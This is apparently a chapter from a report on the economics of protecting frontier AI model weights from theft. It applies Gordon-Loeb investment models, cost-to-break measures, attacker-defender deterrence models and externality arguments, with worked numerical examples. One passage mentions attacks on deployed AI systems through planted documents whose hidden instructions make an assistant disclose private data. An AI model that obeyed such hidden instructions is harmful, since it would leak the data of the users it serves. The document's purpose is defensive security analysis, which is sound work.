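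Security budgets and headcounts leave out some security effort, such as delays to training. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new frontier model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use, or about $1 billion a month. If the delay left even a tenth of that capacity idle for a month, it cost about $100 million, which the accounts would record as research.

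## Spending set by the value of the asset

Under the third yardstick, the developer estimates the chance of a theft and what it would cost, and buys security for as long as each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. By the same test, delaying a training run at a cost of $100 million makes sense if the delay prevents more than $100 million of expected loss. The developer can't determine this from a spending ratio, because neither revenue nor the compute bill measures what a theft would cost.

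A board would apply the same test to a sprinkler system. The test doesn't depend on other firms having chosen their spending well. It also covers a model that earns nothing, as long as the developer would still lose something if the model were stolen.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

The standard version of the calculation comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They consider a firm with one set of information to protect and one decision to make, which is how much to spend on top of its existing security. The calculation has four parts:

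- v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra.
- L is the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks at all. If a breach would cost $10 billion and the chance of an attempt is one half, L is $5 billion.
- z is the extra spending.
- S(z, v) is the breach function, which gives the probability that an attack succeeds after the firm has spent z.

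The expected loss is vL before the extra spending and S(z, v)L after it. The net benefit is therefore

(v − S(z, v))L − z

and the firm should choose the z that makes this as large as possible. Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar lowers the breach probability, but by less than the dollar before it. Under that assumption, the best stopping point is where one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. If even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, the firm should spend nothing extra.

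To get figures out of this, someone has to choose a breach function. Gordon and Loeb worked through two classes:

- Class I: S(z, v) = v/(αz + 1)^β, with α above 0 and β at least 1
- Class II: S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1), with α above 0

In both classes, α measures how much security a dollar buys, as does β in class I. Gordon and Loeb proved that for every function in either class, the best amount to spend is less than 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the expected loss, where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

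The 37 per cent limit is a share of the expected loss, which is usually far smaller than the value of the asset. It applies only to extra spending, not to the whole security budget. Most importantly, it is a maximum, and the optimal amount can be much lower. For class I functions with β = 1, the optimum never exceeds 25 per cent of the expected loss, and it can be zero.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a 20 per cent chance of losing its weights to a thief this year, and the theft would cost it $5 billion. The expected loss is then $1 billion. These figures are invented. The example assumes that someone is certain to try to steal the weights, which is reasonable given RAND's estimate of how many OC4 operations a leading cyber power can mount.

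Suppose also that the breach function is S = v/(αz + 1) and that the first $100 million would halve the chance of theft. Then α is 0.01 per million dollars. For this function, the best amount to spend is

z = (√(vαL) − 1)/α

With amounts in millions of dollars, vαL is 0.2 × 0.01 × 5,000, or 10. The square root of 10 is 3.16. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 0.01 gives an optimum of $216 million. The table compares this with other amounts.

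| Extra spending | Chance of theft | Remaining expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| $100 million | 10% | $500 million | $600 million |
| $216 million (the optimum) | 6.3% | $316 million | $532 million |
| $368 million (the 37% ceiling) | 4.3% | $214 million | $582 million |
| $1,000 million | 1.8% | $91 million | $1,091 million |

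The optimal spending is 22 per cent of the expected loss. A developer that spent up to the ceiling would exceed this optimum by $152 million and be $49 million worse off on balance.

The optimum also leaves a 6.3 per cent chance of theft. A developer that faced the same situation and made the same choice every year would have a 48 per cent chance of at least one theft in ten years. This level of spending would be efficient given only the developer's own losses, but few people would call it secure.

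The right budget depends heavily on how much security the money buys. If halving the chance of theft cost only $25 million, the developer should spend $133 million, which would leave a 3.2 per cent risk. If it cost $250 million, the developer should spend $250 million and accept a 10 per cent risk. If it cost $1 billion, the developer should spend nothing. The best budget therefore rises and then falls as protection gets more expensive. This is a problem for AI developers because protection is most expensive against the attackers they have most reason to fear.

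The optimum also depends on the breach function. A class II function with the same starting risk, which the first $100 million also halves, gives an optimum of $279 million, not far from the class I figure of $216 million. The results can differ much more when the starting risk is higher. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, so v might be 96 per cent. With both values of α unchanged, the optimum is then $593 million for class I and zero for class II. Class II describes information that is almost hopeless to protect, such as Gordon and Loeb's example of a planned sale of a business unit that many people already know about. Algorithmic insights held in forty people's heads may fit class II, and weights on a few guarded servers are probably closer to class I, but nobody has the data to check.

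### When the 37 per cent ceiling holds

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling applied beyond their two classes. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that it holds for any breach function that never rises with spending and is log-convex, meaning that each extra dollar cuts the breach probability by no larger a percentage than the dollar before it. If the first $100 million halves the risk, the second $100 million can at most halve it again.

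To prove the 1/e bound, let z be the optimal spending and R the expected loss that remains. At the optimum, one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by one dollar, which is a proportional cut of 1/R. Log-convexity means that every earlier dollar made a proportional cut at least as large, so the original expected loss, vL, must have been at least R × e^(z/R). Therefore z/(vL) is at most (z/R) × e^(−z/R), which cannot exceed 1/e because x × e^(−x) is never larger than 1/e.

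Lelarge also gave a reason to expect log-convexity. If protections work independently, an attacker has to get past each of them, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each one. If a firm buys the best-value protections first, each later one cuts the attacker's chance by a smaller proportion for the same money. This assumes that a firm can buy part of a protection, which it usually can't. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, Baryshnikov also generalised the ceiling in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule* (2012).

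The guarantee no longer holds when later spending is proportionally more effective than earlier spending. On an S-shaped curve, for example, the first dollars achieve little and the middle ones a lot. Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, note in their survey of earlier work that the optimum can exceed 37 per cent for such functions.

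Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found counterexamples that don't need an S-shape. He started with the function S = v(1 − z/b)^k, in which spending b makes a breach impossible. With k just above 2, optimal spending can come close to half the expected loss. In the worked example, if $1 billion would rule out theft, the developer should spend nearly $500 million. Willemson then adjusted the function to meet all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions and got the same result. When he dropped one smoothness condition, optimal spending could approach 100 per cent of the expected loss.

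Protection against states may well violate the condition. Vetting researchers achieves little while anyone on the network can copy the weights, and even if the network is locked down, a bribed administrator may be able to walk out with a disk. Unlike Lelarge's independent protections, measures that work only in combination give weak returns until the last one is in place.

Fixed costs can also justify spending above the ceiling. Gordon and Loeb assumed that a firm could add to its existing security in small amounts, but a developer that wants to stop OC4 attackers may first have to pay for a new building. Suppose the $216 million in the example were useful only after the developer had spent $300 million on a secure site, which alone would stop nobody. The total would be $516 million, or 52 per cent of the expected loss, and the developer would still be $168 million better off than if it did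 nothing. If the site cost more than about $468 million, the developer should not build it.

For AI developers, the 37 per cent ceiling is a reasonable check on improvements to ordinary security, such as better monitoring or more staff, but a poor reason to reject a move from one security level to the next.

Gordon and Loeb wrote that their model is not intended for national or public assets, or for losses that could be catastrophic. The calculation treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. A developer that the larger loss would destroy should therefore spend more than the formula gives. The formula also leaves out losses to anyone outside the firm and assumes that attackers don't react to the defences they meet.

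### Spending over several years

The original calculation covers a single period, as if the firm bought all its security anew each time. In Krutilla and colleagues' version, the firm builds up a stock of security equipment, software and skills that loses some of its value every year. Because most of the stock survives from one year to the next, each unit of protection costs less per year, so the firm should hold more of it.

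Suppose the security assets in the worked example lose 20 per cent of their value a year and the developer wants a 10 per cent return on its money. The formula then gives security assets worth $477 million, more than twice the earlier optimum, and a 3.5 per cent chance of theft. Once the developer has built up those assets, replacing what wears out costs about $95 million a year. Money spent on salaries for guards and analysts doesn't buy a lasting asset, so the true figures would fall somewhere between these and the earlier ones.

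*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) adds a threat that changes over time. Each attack makes another more likely for a while, as happens when attackers discover a new software flaw. The best level of spending rises when attacks cluster and falls when defences go out of date faster. For a firm that started with little security, a budget that responded to attacks did up to 15 per cent better than the best constant budget. But for a firm that started with no extra protection, it did at most 0.6 per cent better than a schedule fixed in advance using the correct average number of attacks. Most of the gain therefore came from varying the budget over the year, and very little from reacting to attacks.

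The simulated firm faced about 60 attacks a year and lost an average of $10,000 per breach. A developer could respond in the same way to a burst of attempted break-ins, if it noticed them. It could not learn much from a series of successful thefts, because it might lose everything it was trying to protect in the first one.

Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI’s New Rating System*, modelled the returns on security spending as rising in steps rather than smoothly. They studied a planned Japanese scheme that gives suppliers a security rating of three to five stars. A rating can deter attackers and attract customers, but spending that falls short of the next star adds nothing to either effect. In their simulations, generous subsidies for the three-star rating could weaken the incentive to reach four stars, so firms settled at the lowest rating. Something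 similar could happen to AI developers if customers or regulators rewarded SL3 well and SL4 hardly any better.

### Putting a price on the weights

All these versions need a figure for L, but developers don't normally sell copies of their best weights, so there is no market price. The table uses four possible estimates of L in the formula from the worked example, with v and α unchanged. The training and research figures are for OpenAI in 2024. The other two are invented. The lost profits assume that a thief's copy costs the developer $400 million a month for four months, and the valuation is a round number for a large developer.

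| What L is based on | L | Best extra spending |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the final training runs | $0.5 billion | Nothing |
| Profits lost to a copier | $1.6 billion | $79 million |
| Cost of research compute | $5 billion | $216 million |
| Value of the whole company | $500 billion | $3.1 billion |

When L is large, an error in estimating it causes a proportionally smaller error in the formula's budget. L is 100 times as large in the last row as in the row above it, but the budget is only 14 times as large. When L is small, a small error can change whether the developer should spend anything.

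Training cost is the easiest of these to find, and the least suitable. Replacement cost is a good measure of loss when a thief takes a lorry, because the owner has to buy another one, but a developer whose weights have been copied doesn't have to train the model again. Training cost is a better measure of what the thief saves, but it understates that too, because it leaves out the earlier experiments.

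The cost of repeating the research includes those experiments, so it is a better guide to how much of a head start the thief gains. But it also includes every dead end, which a competitor who already knows what works can skip. And the developer has spent the money whether or not anyone steals the weights. A theft puts its future income at risk, which may be much more or much less than it spent.

Gordon and Loeb suggest measuring the loss from a breach as the present value of profits from current and future lost sales. *Investing in Cybersecurity* adds the costs of finding and repairing the breach, damage to the firm's reputation, and successful lawsuits. This is the right approach in principle for measuring the developer's own loss.

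Lost profits depend on who steals the model. A company that openly sold a cheaper copy could take many of the developer's customers, though it would need a lot of computing power and would risk being sued. An intelligence service that ran the model in secret would take none, and a developer that never found out wouldn't pay for an investigation either. A theft by a state could therefore cost the developer almost nothing, so the formula would set a budget near zero for defending against the kind of thief who could do the most harm to other people.

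A company's valuation, by contrast, is too high a figure for L unless a theft would put the company out of business. It includes the staff, customers, data centres and future models, all of which the developer keeps after a theft. A valuation can also double in a good year for technology shares without any change in the weights.

A developer could use the expected fall in its valuation instead. If a theft would reduce a $500 billion valuation by 2 per cent, the loss L would be $10 billion and the best extra spending would be $347 million. This measure comes closest to what investors would lose, because it includes harm to future business. But the 2 per cent is a guess. Economists usually estimate such effects from past cases, and no theft of leading weights has been publicly confirmed.

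Lost profits, or the fall in valuation that reflects them, are therefore the best basis for estimating the developer's own loss. Training and research costs mainly help estimate the thief's gain.

### How fast weights lose their value

The table assumed that a stolen copy would hurt the developer for four months. The real period is uncertain but probably short. Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single index of model capability. The lead on that index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the leader by about four months.

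Seven weeks is too short an estimate of a model's useful life. A model that slips from first place to second is nearly as useful as it was the day before, and its developer can keep selling it. The four-month gap is more relevant because it shows roughly when a thief could have downloaded an equally good model for free, after which a stolen copy adds little.

If the damage is the same every month until open models catch up, the theft costs $1.6 billion, as in the table. If the damage shrinks steadily to nothing over that period, the theft costs $800 million and the best extra spending falls from $79 million to $26 million. By this reasoning, heavy security looks like a waste of money when progress is rapid.

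However, the developer is protecting a series of models, and a thief who gets into the network may stay there. Suppose the developer releases a better model every four months and an intruder copies three over a year. At $1.6 billion each, the loss is $4.8 billion and the best extra spending is $210 million, almost the same as in the original example. Depreciation greatly reduces the loss from a single copy but has much less effect on the loss from an undetected break-in. Depreciation therefore strengthens the case for spending on detecting intruders and removing them quickly.

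Some losses also outlast the model's lead. If a thief uses a stolen model to break into a power company in the first month, the damage remains after an equally capable open model comes out in the fifth. A model stolen before its release gives the thief a longer advantage, because the four months count from the day the developer could have put it on sale. An index of general capability may not show a much longer gap in one dangerous skill. And the gap could widen if the companies behind the best open models stopped publishing their weights.

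Since assets lose value at different speeds, a developer should value them separately. *Investing in Cybersecurity* illustrates this with an imaginary maker of household appliances, which sorts its information into 20 groups by value and chance of a breach. The firm adds $1 million at a time to each group as long as the next million prevents at least $1 million in expected loss. No group gets more than $4 million. A group worth $100 million gets the full $4 million if its chance of a breach is 60 per cent, but less if the chance is 80 per cent, because the example assumes that the first few millions do more good where the risk is highest.

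An AI developer could use the same method for its unreleased models, current products, older weights and algorithmic insights. Older weights would need little extra protection once an open model had matched them. Insights might deserve a larger share of the security budget than their cost alone would justify, because they stay useful to a thief until the rest of the industry discovers them.

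## Spending set by the attacker's cost

The fourth yardstick is the cost to compromise, which is what an attacker must spend to succeed against a given system. The defence is adequate if this cost is more than the attacker would gain or can afford. Unlike a budget based on the value of the asset, this yardstick takes account of how attackers respond to defences. If a developer strengthens its defences, an intelligence service can send more people, look for an easier way in, or give up.

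The main argument for judging security spending by the attacker's cost is that it measures what the spending achieves. Suppose two developers have the same revenue and each spend $200 million a year on security. At the first, an attacker could get the weights by paying an administrator $2 million. At the second, the cheapest way to get them would cost $50 million. Both developers spend the same share of revenue on security, but stealing the second developer's weights would cost 25 times as much.

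How much security a developer needs doesn't depend on its size. A laboratory with 50 staff and no revenue may hold weights that a state would value as highly as those of a company with billions in sales, and its weights then need to be just as expensive to steal. The developer also doesn't have to estimate its own loss from a theft, because the required security depends on the thief's gain.

Comparing the cost of an attack with the attacker's budget is simpler than comparing it with the attacker's gain, and is roughly how RAND's classes work. An OC4 operation has up to $10 million to spend, so it should fail against a system that costs $50 million to compromise. Comparing the cost with the gain makes more sense for an attacker that could raise as much money as the theft would justify.

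### Cost to break

Stuart Schechter, a computer scientist then at Harvard, developed the idea for ordinary software. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002), he defined a system's cost to break as the least anyone could expect to spend to find and exploit a flaw in it. He took the measure from cryptographers, who judge a cipher by what it would cost to break with the cheapest equipment and the best known methods.

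Because the definition uses the lowest cost, only the cheapest route counts. If a developer spends $100 million hardening its servers but an engineer would still copy the weights for $2 million, the cost to break remains $2 million.

Schechter wanted software makers to be able to prove to buyers that their products were more secure than a rival's. He proposed measuring a product's cost to break by paying for flaws. If a firm offers $50,000 for a flaw in a rival's product that lets an attacker in, and somebody supplies one, the rival's cost to break is at most $50,000, since a criminal could have bought the same flaw. If the firm offers $100,000 for every such flaw in its own product and repairs each one until the reports stop, it can claim a cost to break of at least $100,000. The firm can avoid overpaying by starting with a low reward and raising it over time.

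An AI developer could use this method for some of its software, but it could hardly invite the public to bribe its staff or break into its buildings. Rewards would therefore leave the attacker's cheapest route untested.

The effort a defence faces also depends heavily on luck and on how the attacker decides when to stop, which a single figure does not show. *Quantitative Evaluation of Risk for Investment Efficient Strategies in Cybersecurity* (Carin, Cybenko and Hughes, 2007) estimated a range of attack times for US military software whose owner could not tolerate losing even one copy. It combined a test attack with a betting market in which other experts predicted how hard each step would be. In its example, the software was worth $30,000 and attacking it cost $60 an hour. An attacker who kept reconsidering whether to continue should give up after 151 hours, with about a 25 per cent chance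 of having succeeded by then. One who had to fix the length of the attack in advance could sensibly plan for up to about 1,300 hours.

### One flaw, several victims

Schechter suggested that a system costing $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money. This holds only if the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief*, analysed what happens when the thief can. Many organisations run the same software, so a thief who finds an unreported flaw can rob one after another until someone notices and the maker fixes it. If there is no shortage of victims, the flaw is worth

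(chance of success × loot − chance of conviction × punishment) / chance that each use exposes the flaw

Suppose each theft yields $100 million if it succeeds, half of them succeed, and nobody can punish the thief. If each use has a 25 per cent chance of exposing the flaw, the flaw is worth $200 million to a thief who never runs out of victims. There are only a few leading AI developers, but with five of them the flaw would still be worth about $153 million. If finding it cost $120 million, no single developer would be worth attacking, but the five together would be.

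Detection is valuable here because it protects the next victim. In the formula, doubling the chance that each use exposes the flaw halves the flaw's value. Schechter and Smith also argue that an organisation known for sharing information about attacks is a less attractive target, since robbing it puts the thief's later income at risk. AI developers that use the same cloud providers and server software have a good reason to share such information.

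Comparing the loot with the attacker's cost works better for insiders, who typically commit one crime against one organisation. A developer can therefore apply the comparison fairly directly to a researcher who might sell a training method. But a high cost to break doesn't guarantee a low risk. *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005) treats the cost to break as one factor in risk, along with the number of possible adversaries and their incentives.

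### The price of deterrence

To set a budget this way, a developer needs to know how much it must spend before attackers give up. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) calculates this by adding an attacker to the Gordon-Loeb model. It adapts a Cold War weapons-deployment model from around 1951.

The defender moves first. It spends z, which lowers the chance that a single attempt succeeds from v to s. The attacker sees s and decides how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs c, and the attacker gains G if at least one succeeds. If the attempts are independent, y of them all fail with probability (1 − s)^y, so the attacker's expected profit is

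G[1 − (1 − s)^y] − cy

Each further attempt adds less to this profit than the one before, because an earlier attempt may already have succeeded. An attacker for whom the first bit of effort doesn't pay should therefore make no effort at all. At y = 0, extra effort brings in −G × ln(1 − s) per attempt and costs c. Setting the two equal gives the deterrence threshold:

s = 1 − e^(−c/G)

A rational attacker stays away if the chance of success per attempt is at or below this level, which is close to c/G when c is small compared with G. If an attempt costs 1 per cent of what the attacker would gain, the defender has to cut the chance of success to about 1 per cent. Ebel and Mitra call the spending that achieves this the price of deterrence.

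In their example, v is 0.75, the defender's loss L and the attacker's gain G are both 10, and an attempt costs 1. The breach function is Gordon and Loeb's class I, with α and β both 1. The threshold is then 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5 per cent. The defender reaches it when 0.75/(z + 1) = 0.095, so the price of deterrence is 6.88. The one-sided formula, which leaves out the attacker's response, gives an optimum of only √7.5 − 1, or 1.74. The table shows what the attacker would do at different levels of spending. The model allows fractions of an attempt.

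| Defender's spending | Chance of success per attempt | Attempts | Chance of a breach | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 1.9 | 93% | 9.28 |
| 1.74 (one-sided optimum) | 27% | 3.6 | 69% | 8.61 |
| 2.15 (most attempts) | 24% | 3.7 | 63% | 8.47 |
| 4 | 15% | 3.0 | 38% | 7.85 |
| 6.88 (price of deterrence) | 9.5% | 0 | 0% | 6.88 |

A defender that spent 1.74 would expect a 27 per cent risk but face a 69 per cent risk, because the attacker would keep trying. The defender's total cost falls with each row of the table, so its best choice is to pay for full deterrence. Full deterrence costs 92 per cent of the original expected loss of 7.5, far above Gordon and Loeb's 37 per cent ceiling. Part of the difference comes from the definition of v. In the one-sided model, v is the chance of a breach from all attacks together, whereas here it is the chance from a single attempt,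 so the defender starts from a worse position.

As a developer improves its security, attacks become more frequent before they stop. When the defence is weak, the attacker will probably succeed within an attempt or two and has little reason to pay for more. Against a stronger defence, the attacker needs more attempts for a good chance of success, and the prize is still worth the extra cost. Once the chance of success per attempt falls below 24 per cent, further attempts add too little to justify their cost, and the attacker cuts back. The chance of a breach falls throughout, so a rise in attacks after a security improvement doesn't show that the money was wasted.

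### What happens when attacks get cheaper

Suppose the cost of an attempt halves to 0.5, perhaps because AI tools do more of the work. The threshold drops to 4.9 per cent, and the spending needed to deter the attacker more than doubles, to about 14.4, even though nothing about the defender has changed. A budget set as a share of revenue or compute would stay the same.

Deterrence costs 14.4, more than the entire loss of 10. The defender's best choice in this model is to spend nothing and accept a 96 per cent chance of a breach, with an expected loss of 9.64. With these numbers, full deterrence is the best choice as long as an attempt costs at least about 0.75. Between roughly 0.64 and 0.75, the defender should buy a little protection and tolerate continued attacks, and below that range it should buy none. A small fall in the cost of attacking can therefore move the efficient budget from its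 highest level to zero.

The result depends heavily on how much protection the money buys. If β were 2, which makes each unit of spending more effective, deterrence would cost 1.81 when an attempt costs the attacker 1, and 2.92 when it costs 0.5. Both are well below the loss, so the defender would have no reason to give up. A developer would need good evidence about its own breach function before concluding that deterrence is unaffordable.

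### Finding flaws and repairing them

Ebel and Mitra's defender can only make attempts less likely to succeed. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, separate spending on finding flaws before an attacker does from spending on repairing the system after an attacker has got in. They study attacks on deployed AI systems through their inputs, such as a document with hidden instructions that make an AI assistant disclose private data. They don't study the theft of weights.

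In their model, the attacker and defender race to find the same flaw. The defender finds flaws at rate m and, if the attacker wins the race, repairs the damage at rate μ. The attacker chooses an amount of search effort a, pays c for each unit of it, and finds flaws at rate ra. A successful attack earns b for each day that it keeps working. The attacker wins with probability ra/(ra + m) and then has 1/μ days on average before the repair, so the expected profit is

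(b/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

The first unit of effort brings in br/(mμ) and costs c. Searching is therefore not worthwhile if

m × μ ≥ br/c

Since the rates of finding and repairing flaws are multiplied, a defender can make up for a low rate in one by raising the other. In Majumdar and Chavan's basic example, both rates start at 1 and their product has to reach 4, so the defender can double both or quadruple one. Improving both is often cheaper. In another example, deterrence costs 2.58 if the defender can improve both rates and 3.40 if it can improve only discovery. Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from real attacks.

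They also find that deterrence isn't always worth the cost. In one case, the defender does best to spend more on both discovery and repair and accept a one in three chance of compromise, down from one in two.

Repair does much less against the theft of weights, because fixing the flaw doesn't recover the stolen copy. Deterrence has to come mostly from preventing the theft, although quick repair helps against an intruder who stays in the network to take later models.

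### A state as the attacker

The developer in the earlier Gordon-Loeb example stood to lose $5 billion, and still faced a 6.3 per cent chance of theft after the optimal extra spending. Suppose that 6.3 per cent is the chance per attempt, that a state would also gain $5 billion from the weights, and that each attempt costs $10 million, the top of RAND's range for an OC4 operation.

By Ebel and Mitra's formulas, the state would be willing to make 53 attempts, at a total cost of about $534 million, and would have a 97 per cent chance of success overall. To deter it, the developer would have to cut the chance of success per attempt to 0.2 per cent, which would cost $9.9 billion.

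These figures probably overstate the danger, because repeated attempts on one developer aren't independent. If the first ten operations fail because the weights never leave a well-guarded building, the eleventh is likely to fail for the same reason. The developer may also notice the early attempts and respond. But attackers learn from their failures. A patient state would probably succeed much more often than 6.3 per cent of the time, even if 97 per cent is too high.

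The $5 billion gain is just as uncertain, and the result depends on it. In Ebel and Mitra's example, raising the gain from 10 to 100 raises the price of deterrence from 6.88 to 74.4. No finite defence will deter a state that regards a model as essential to its security and would pay almost anything for it, although its attack may still fail for lack of skill or time.

Carin and colleagues offer a way to limit the estimate. They assume the adversary can develop the asset itself, so it shouldn't pay more to steal the asset than development would cost. A state that could build an equivalent model for $5 billion would gain at most about $5 billion by stealing one, plus the value of the time saved. This limit works for a state with plenty of chips and engineers, but not for one that can't get enough chips to train such a model at any price yet has enough to run a stolen copy.

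The cost of an attempt may also depend on whether the attacker already has the tool. Schneider (2007) notes that designing an attack can cost a very different amount from launching it. If a state has already spent $50 million on a tool that costs $1 million to use, only the $1 million affects its decision about the next target. So a defence that would have deterred the state from building the tool may not deter it from using the tool. Ebel and Mitra leave such fixed costs to later work.

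Their model also assumes that both sides are rational and well informed. But developers keep the details of their security secret, so an attacker may not know its chance of success. A state that overestimates its chances may attack a system that should have deterred it. Some attackers also don't weigh costs against financial gains. Schechter and Smith exclude terrorists from their main analysis for this reason, and Schneider points out that strong motivation can make up for a lack of funds. An official under orders to obtain an AI model may keep trying long after the attack stops being worth the money.

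The Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial* (2025) questions whether governments can rely on defence and resilience to deter state-backed attackers. If they can't, the cost of an attack would also have to include consequences such as sanctions or retaliation. These would raise c in the model, but a company can't impose them by itself.

### When deterrence costs more than the loss

Even if the developer knew all the figures, it might not want to pay for deterrence. In the example with the state, deterrence costs $9.9 billion, while a theft would cost the developer itself only $5 billion. Spending nothing extra leaves theft almost certain but is cheaper for the developer, with an expected loss of $4.96 billion.

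Carin and colleagues warn owners against a Pyrrhic victory, in which protecting an asset costs the owner more than obtaining it costs the adversary. That rule fits their model, where the owner aims to stay ahead of the adversary, but it is too strict for a developer whose weights could be used to do great harm if stolen. Spending $1 billion to stop a $50 million operation is worthwhile if the operation would otherwise cause $10 billion of damage.

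In the same example, paying for deterrence becomes the best choice once the loss reaches about $10 billion. The developer itself would lose only half of that, so whether it should spend the $9.9 billion depends on whether the $5 billion of harm to other people counts.

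## Whose losses should count?

A developer that acts only for its shareholders will ignore harm to other people unless that harm leads to lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. Yet most of the damage from stolen weights could fall on the public and the developer's own country.

### Adding external loss to the calculation

Gordon and Loeb's original model leaves out these losses. In 2015 they added them, together with Lucyshyn and Zhou, in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*. The loss L becomes the sum of the firm's private loss, L_P, and the external loss, L_E. The best spending for society is then the z that maximises

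(v − S(z, v))(L_P + L_E) − z

The firm maximises the same expression without L_E. When L_E is included, each dollar of protection prevents more loss, so the publicly optimal level of spending is at least as high as the private optimum.

The four economists concluded that counting external loss raises optimal spending by at most 37 per cent of the expected external loss. It is safest to read this as describing the ceiling on optimal spending, which rises by exactly that amount. The optimum itself usually rises by much less, but it can rise by slightly more if the firm's own losses justify no spending. With the class I breach function from the earlier example, a private loss of $500 million justifies no extra spending. Adding $500 million of external loss raises the optimum to $41 million, which is 41 per cent of the extra expected loss.

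The developer in that example started with a 20 per cent chance of theft and stood to lose $5 billion. Suppose a theft would also cost other people $45 billion.

| | Developer counts only its own loss | Developer counts all losses |
|---|---|---|
| Best extra spending | $216 million | $900 million |
| Chance of theft | 6.3% | 2% |
| Developer's remaining expected loss | $316 million | $100 million |
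| Other people's remaining expected loss | $2,846 million | $900 million |
| Spending plus all expected losses | $3,378 million | $1,900 million |

The $684 million increase is about 8 per cent of the original expected external loss of $9 billion, well below the 37 per cent limit.

No fixed share of revenue can be right for both a developer that earns $1 billion and one that earns $65 billion, as long as their weights would do similar harm if stolen and cost about the same to protect. An extra $900 million for security is 90 per cent of the smaller developer's revenue and 1.4 per cent of the larger one's. If both spent an extra 1.4 per cent, the smaller developer would spend only $14 million, and the chance of theft would still be 17.5 per cent. If both spent an extra 90 per cent, the larger one would spend $58.5 billion, which is 65 times the $900 million.

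The $45 billion figure is invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real one. As with private losses, though, the budget changes much less than the estimate. If the external loss were $4.5 billion, a tenth as large, the best extra spending would be $336 million, which is more than a third of $900 million.

### A company cannot lose more than it is worth

One way to make a developer count other people's losses is to make it pay for them. But a company can pay only what it has, and limited liability means its shareholders lose at most the value of their shares. Lawyers call a party that can't pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof".

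Shavell (2005) modelled how people behave when their assets are smaller than the harm they might do. They take too little care and engage in the harmful activity too often, because others bear part of the expected loss. He modelled individuals but expected many of the conclusions to hold for firms. An AI developer in this position may train a dangerous model that it would not have trained if it had to bear the full risk.

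The table applies this to the example. It assumes that a theft does $50 billion of harm in total and that courts would make the developer pay for all of it, up to everything the company is worth.

| Value of the developer | Best extra spending for the developer | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | Nothing | 20% |
| $2 billion | $100 million | 10% |
| $20 billion | $532 million | 3.2% |
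| $50 billion or more | $900 million | 2% |

A small laboratory with very capable weights is therefore the worst case. It has the least to lose, so even the strictest liability would give it little reason to protect the weights.

Even the largest AI developers probably could not cover the damage from a major attack by themselves, according to an article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security. The article notes that Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion in damage and that an attack on infrastructure with an AI system could cause more. A company valued at $500 billion could cover that on paper, but much of its value consists of expected future profits, which investors might stop expecting when the claims arrived.

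### The case for treating weights and insights as strategic assets

Some of the external loss would be ordinary damage, such as the cost of cyberattacks. The larger and more disputed part is the loss to a country whose rival obtains its best models. Governments have long called certain goods "strategic" without agreeing on what the word means. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, proposed a definition that fits the question here. They treat an asset's strategic level as the product of three factors:

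- its importance to the economy or the military
- its externalities, meaning the benefits and risks that firms or individual military organisations won't attend to properly on their own
- how far those externalities are rivalrous between nations, so that one country's gain is another's loss

An asset that scores near zero on any factor is not strategic in this sense, because the factors are multiplied together. Even nuclear weapons may score low on the second factor, since the states that own them already bear the consequences. Model weights could score higher because private companies own them.

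The definition does not depend on how much money the asset earns. Ding and Dafoe describe Avtex, an American clothing-fibre company that announced in 1988 that it was closing because of foreign competition. The company turned out to be the only producer of a rayon fibre that the United States needed for missiles and rockets. Finding a substitute would have taken longer than the existing stocks would last, so the government and the aerospace industry negotiated a deal to keep the company open. A security budget based on Avtex's sales would not have reflected what the government stood to lose.

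Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most forceful case for treating AI this way in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expects AI that can do AI research to decide the military balance between states. The theft he fears most is of such a model's weights just before it starts to speed up research, because China could then automate its own research at once and erase the American lead. He thinks developers should guard these secrets as closely as the blueprints of a bomber or a submarine.

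His argument about algorithmic insights relies less on a single dramatic event. He estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, so a two-year lead in methods is worth roughly ten times as much compute. He compares this with US export controls on chips, which he thinks raise compute costs for Chinese developers about threefold and cost American investors hundreds of billions of dollars. If the government accepts that cost to create a threefold gap, letting poor security erase a gap of the same size is inconsistent. The comparison works even for readers who doubt his predictions about superintelligence, if they think the export controls are worth having.

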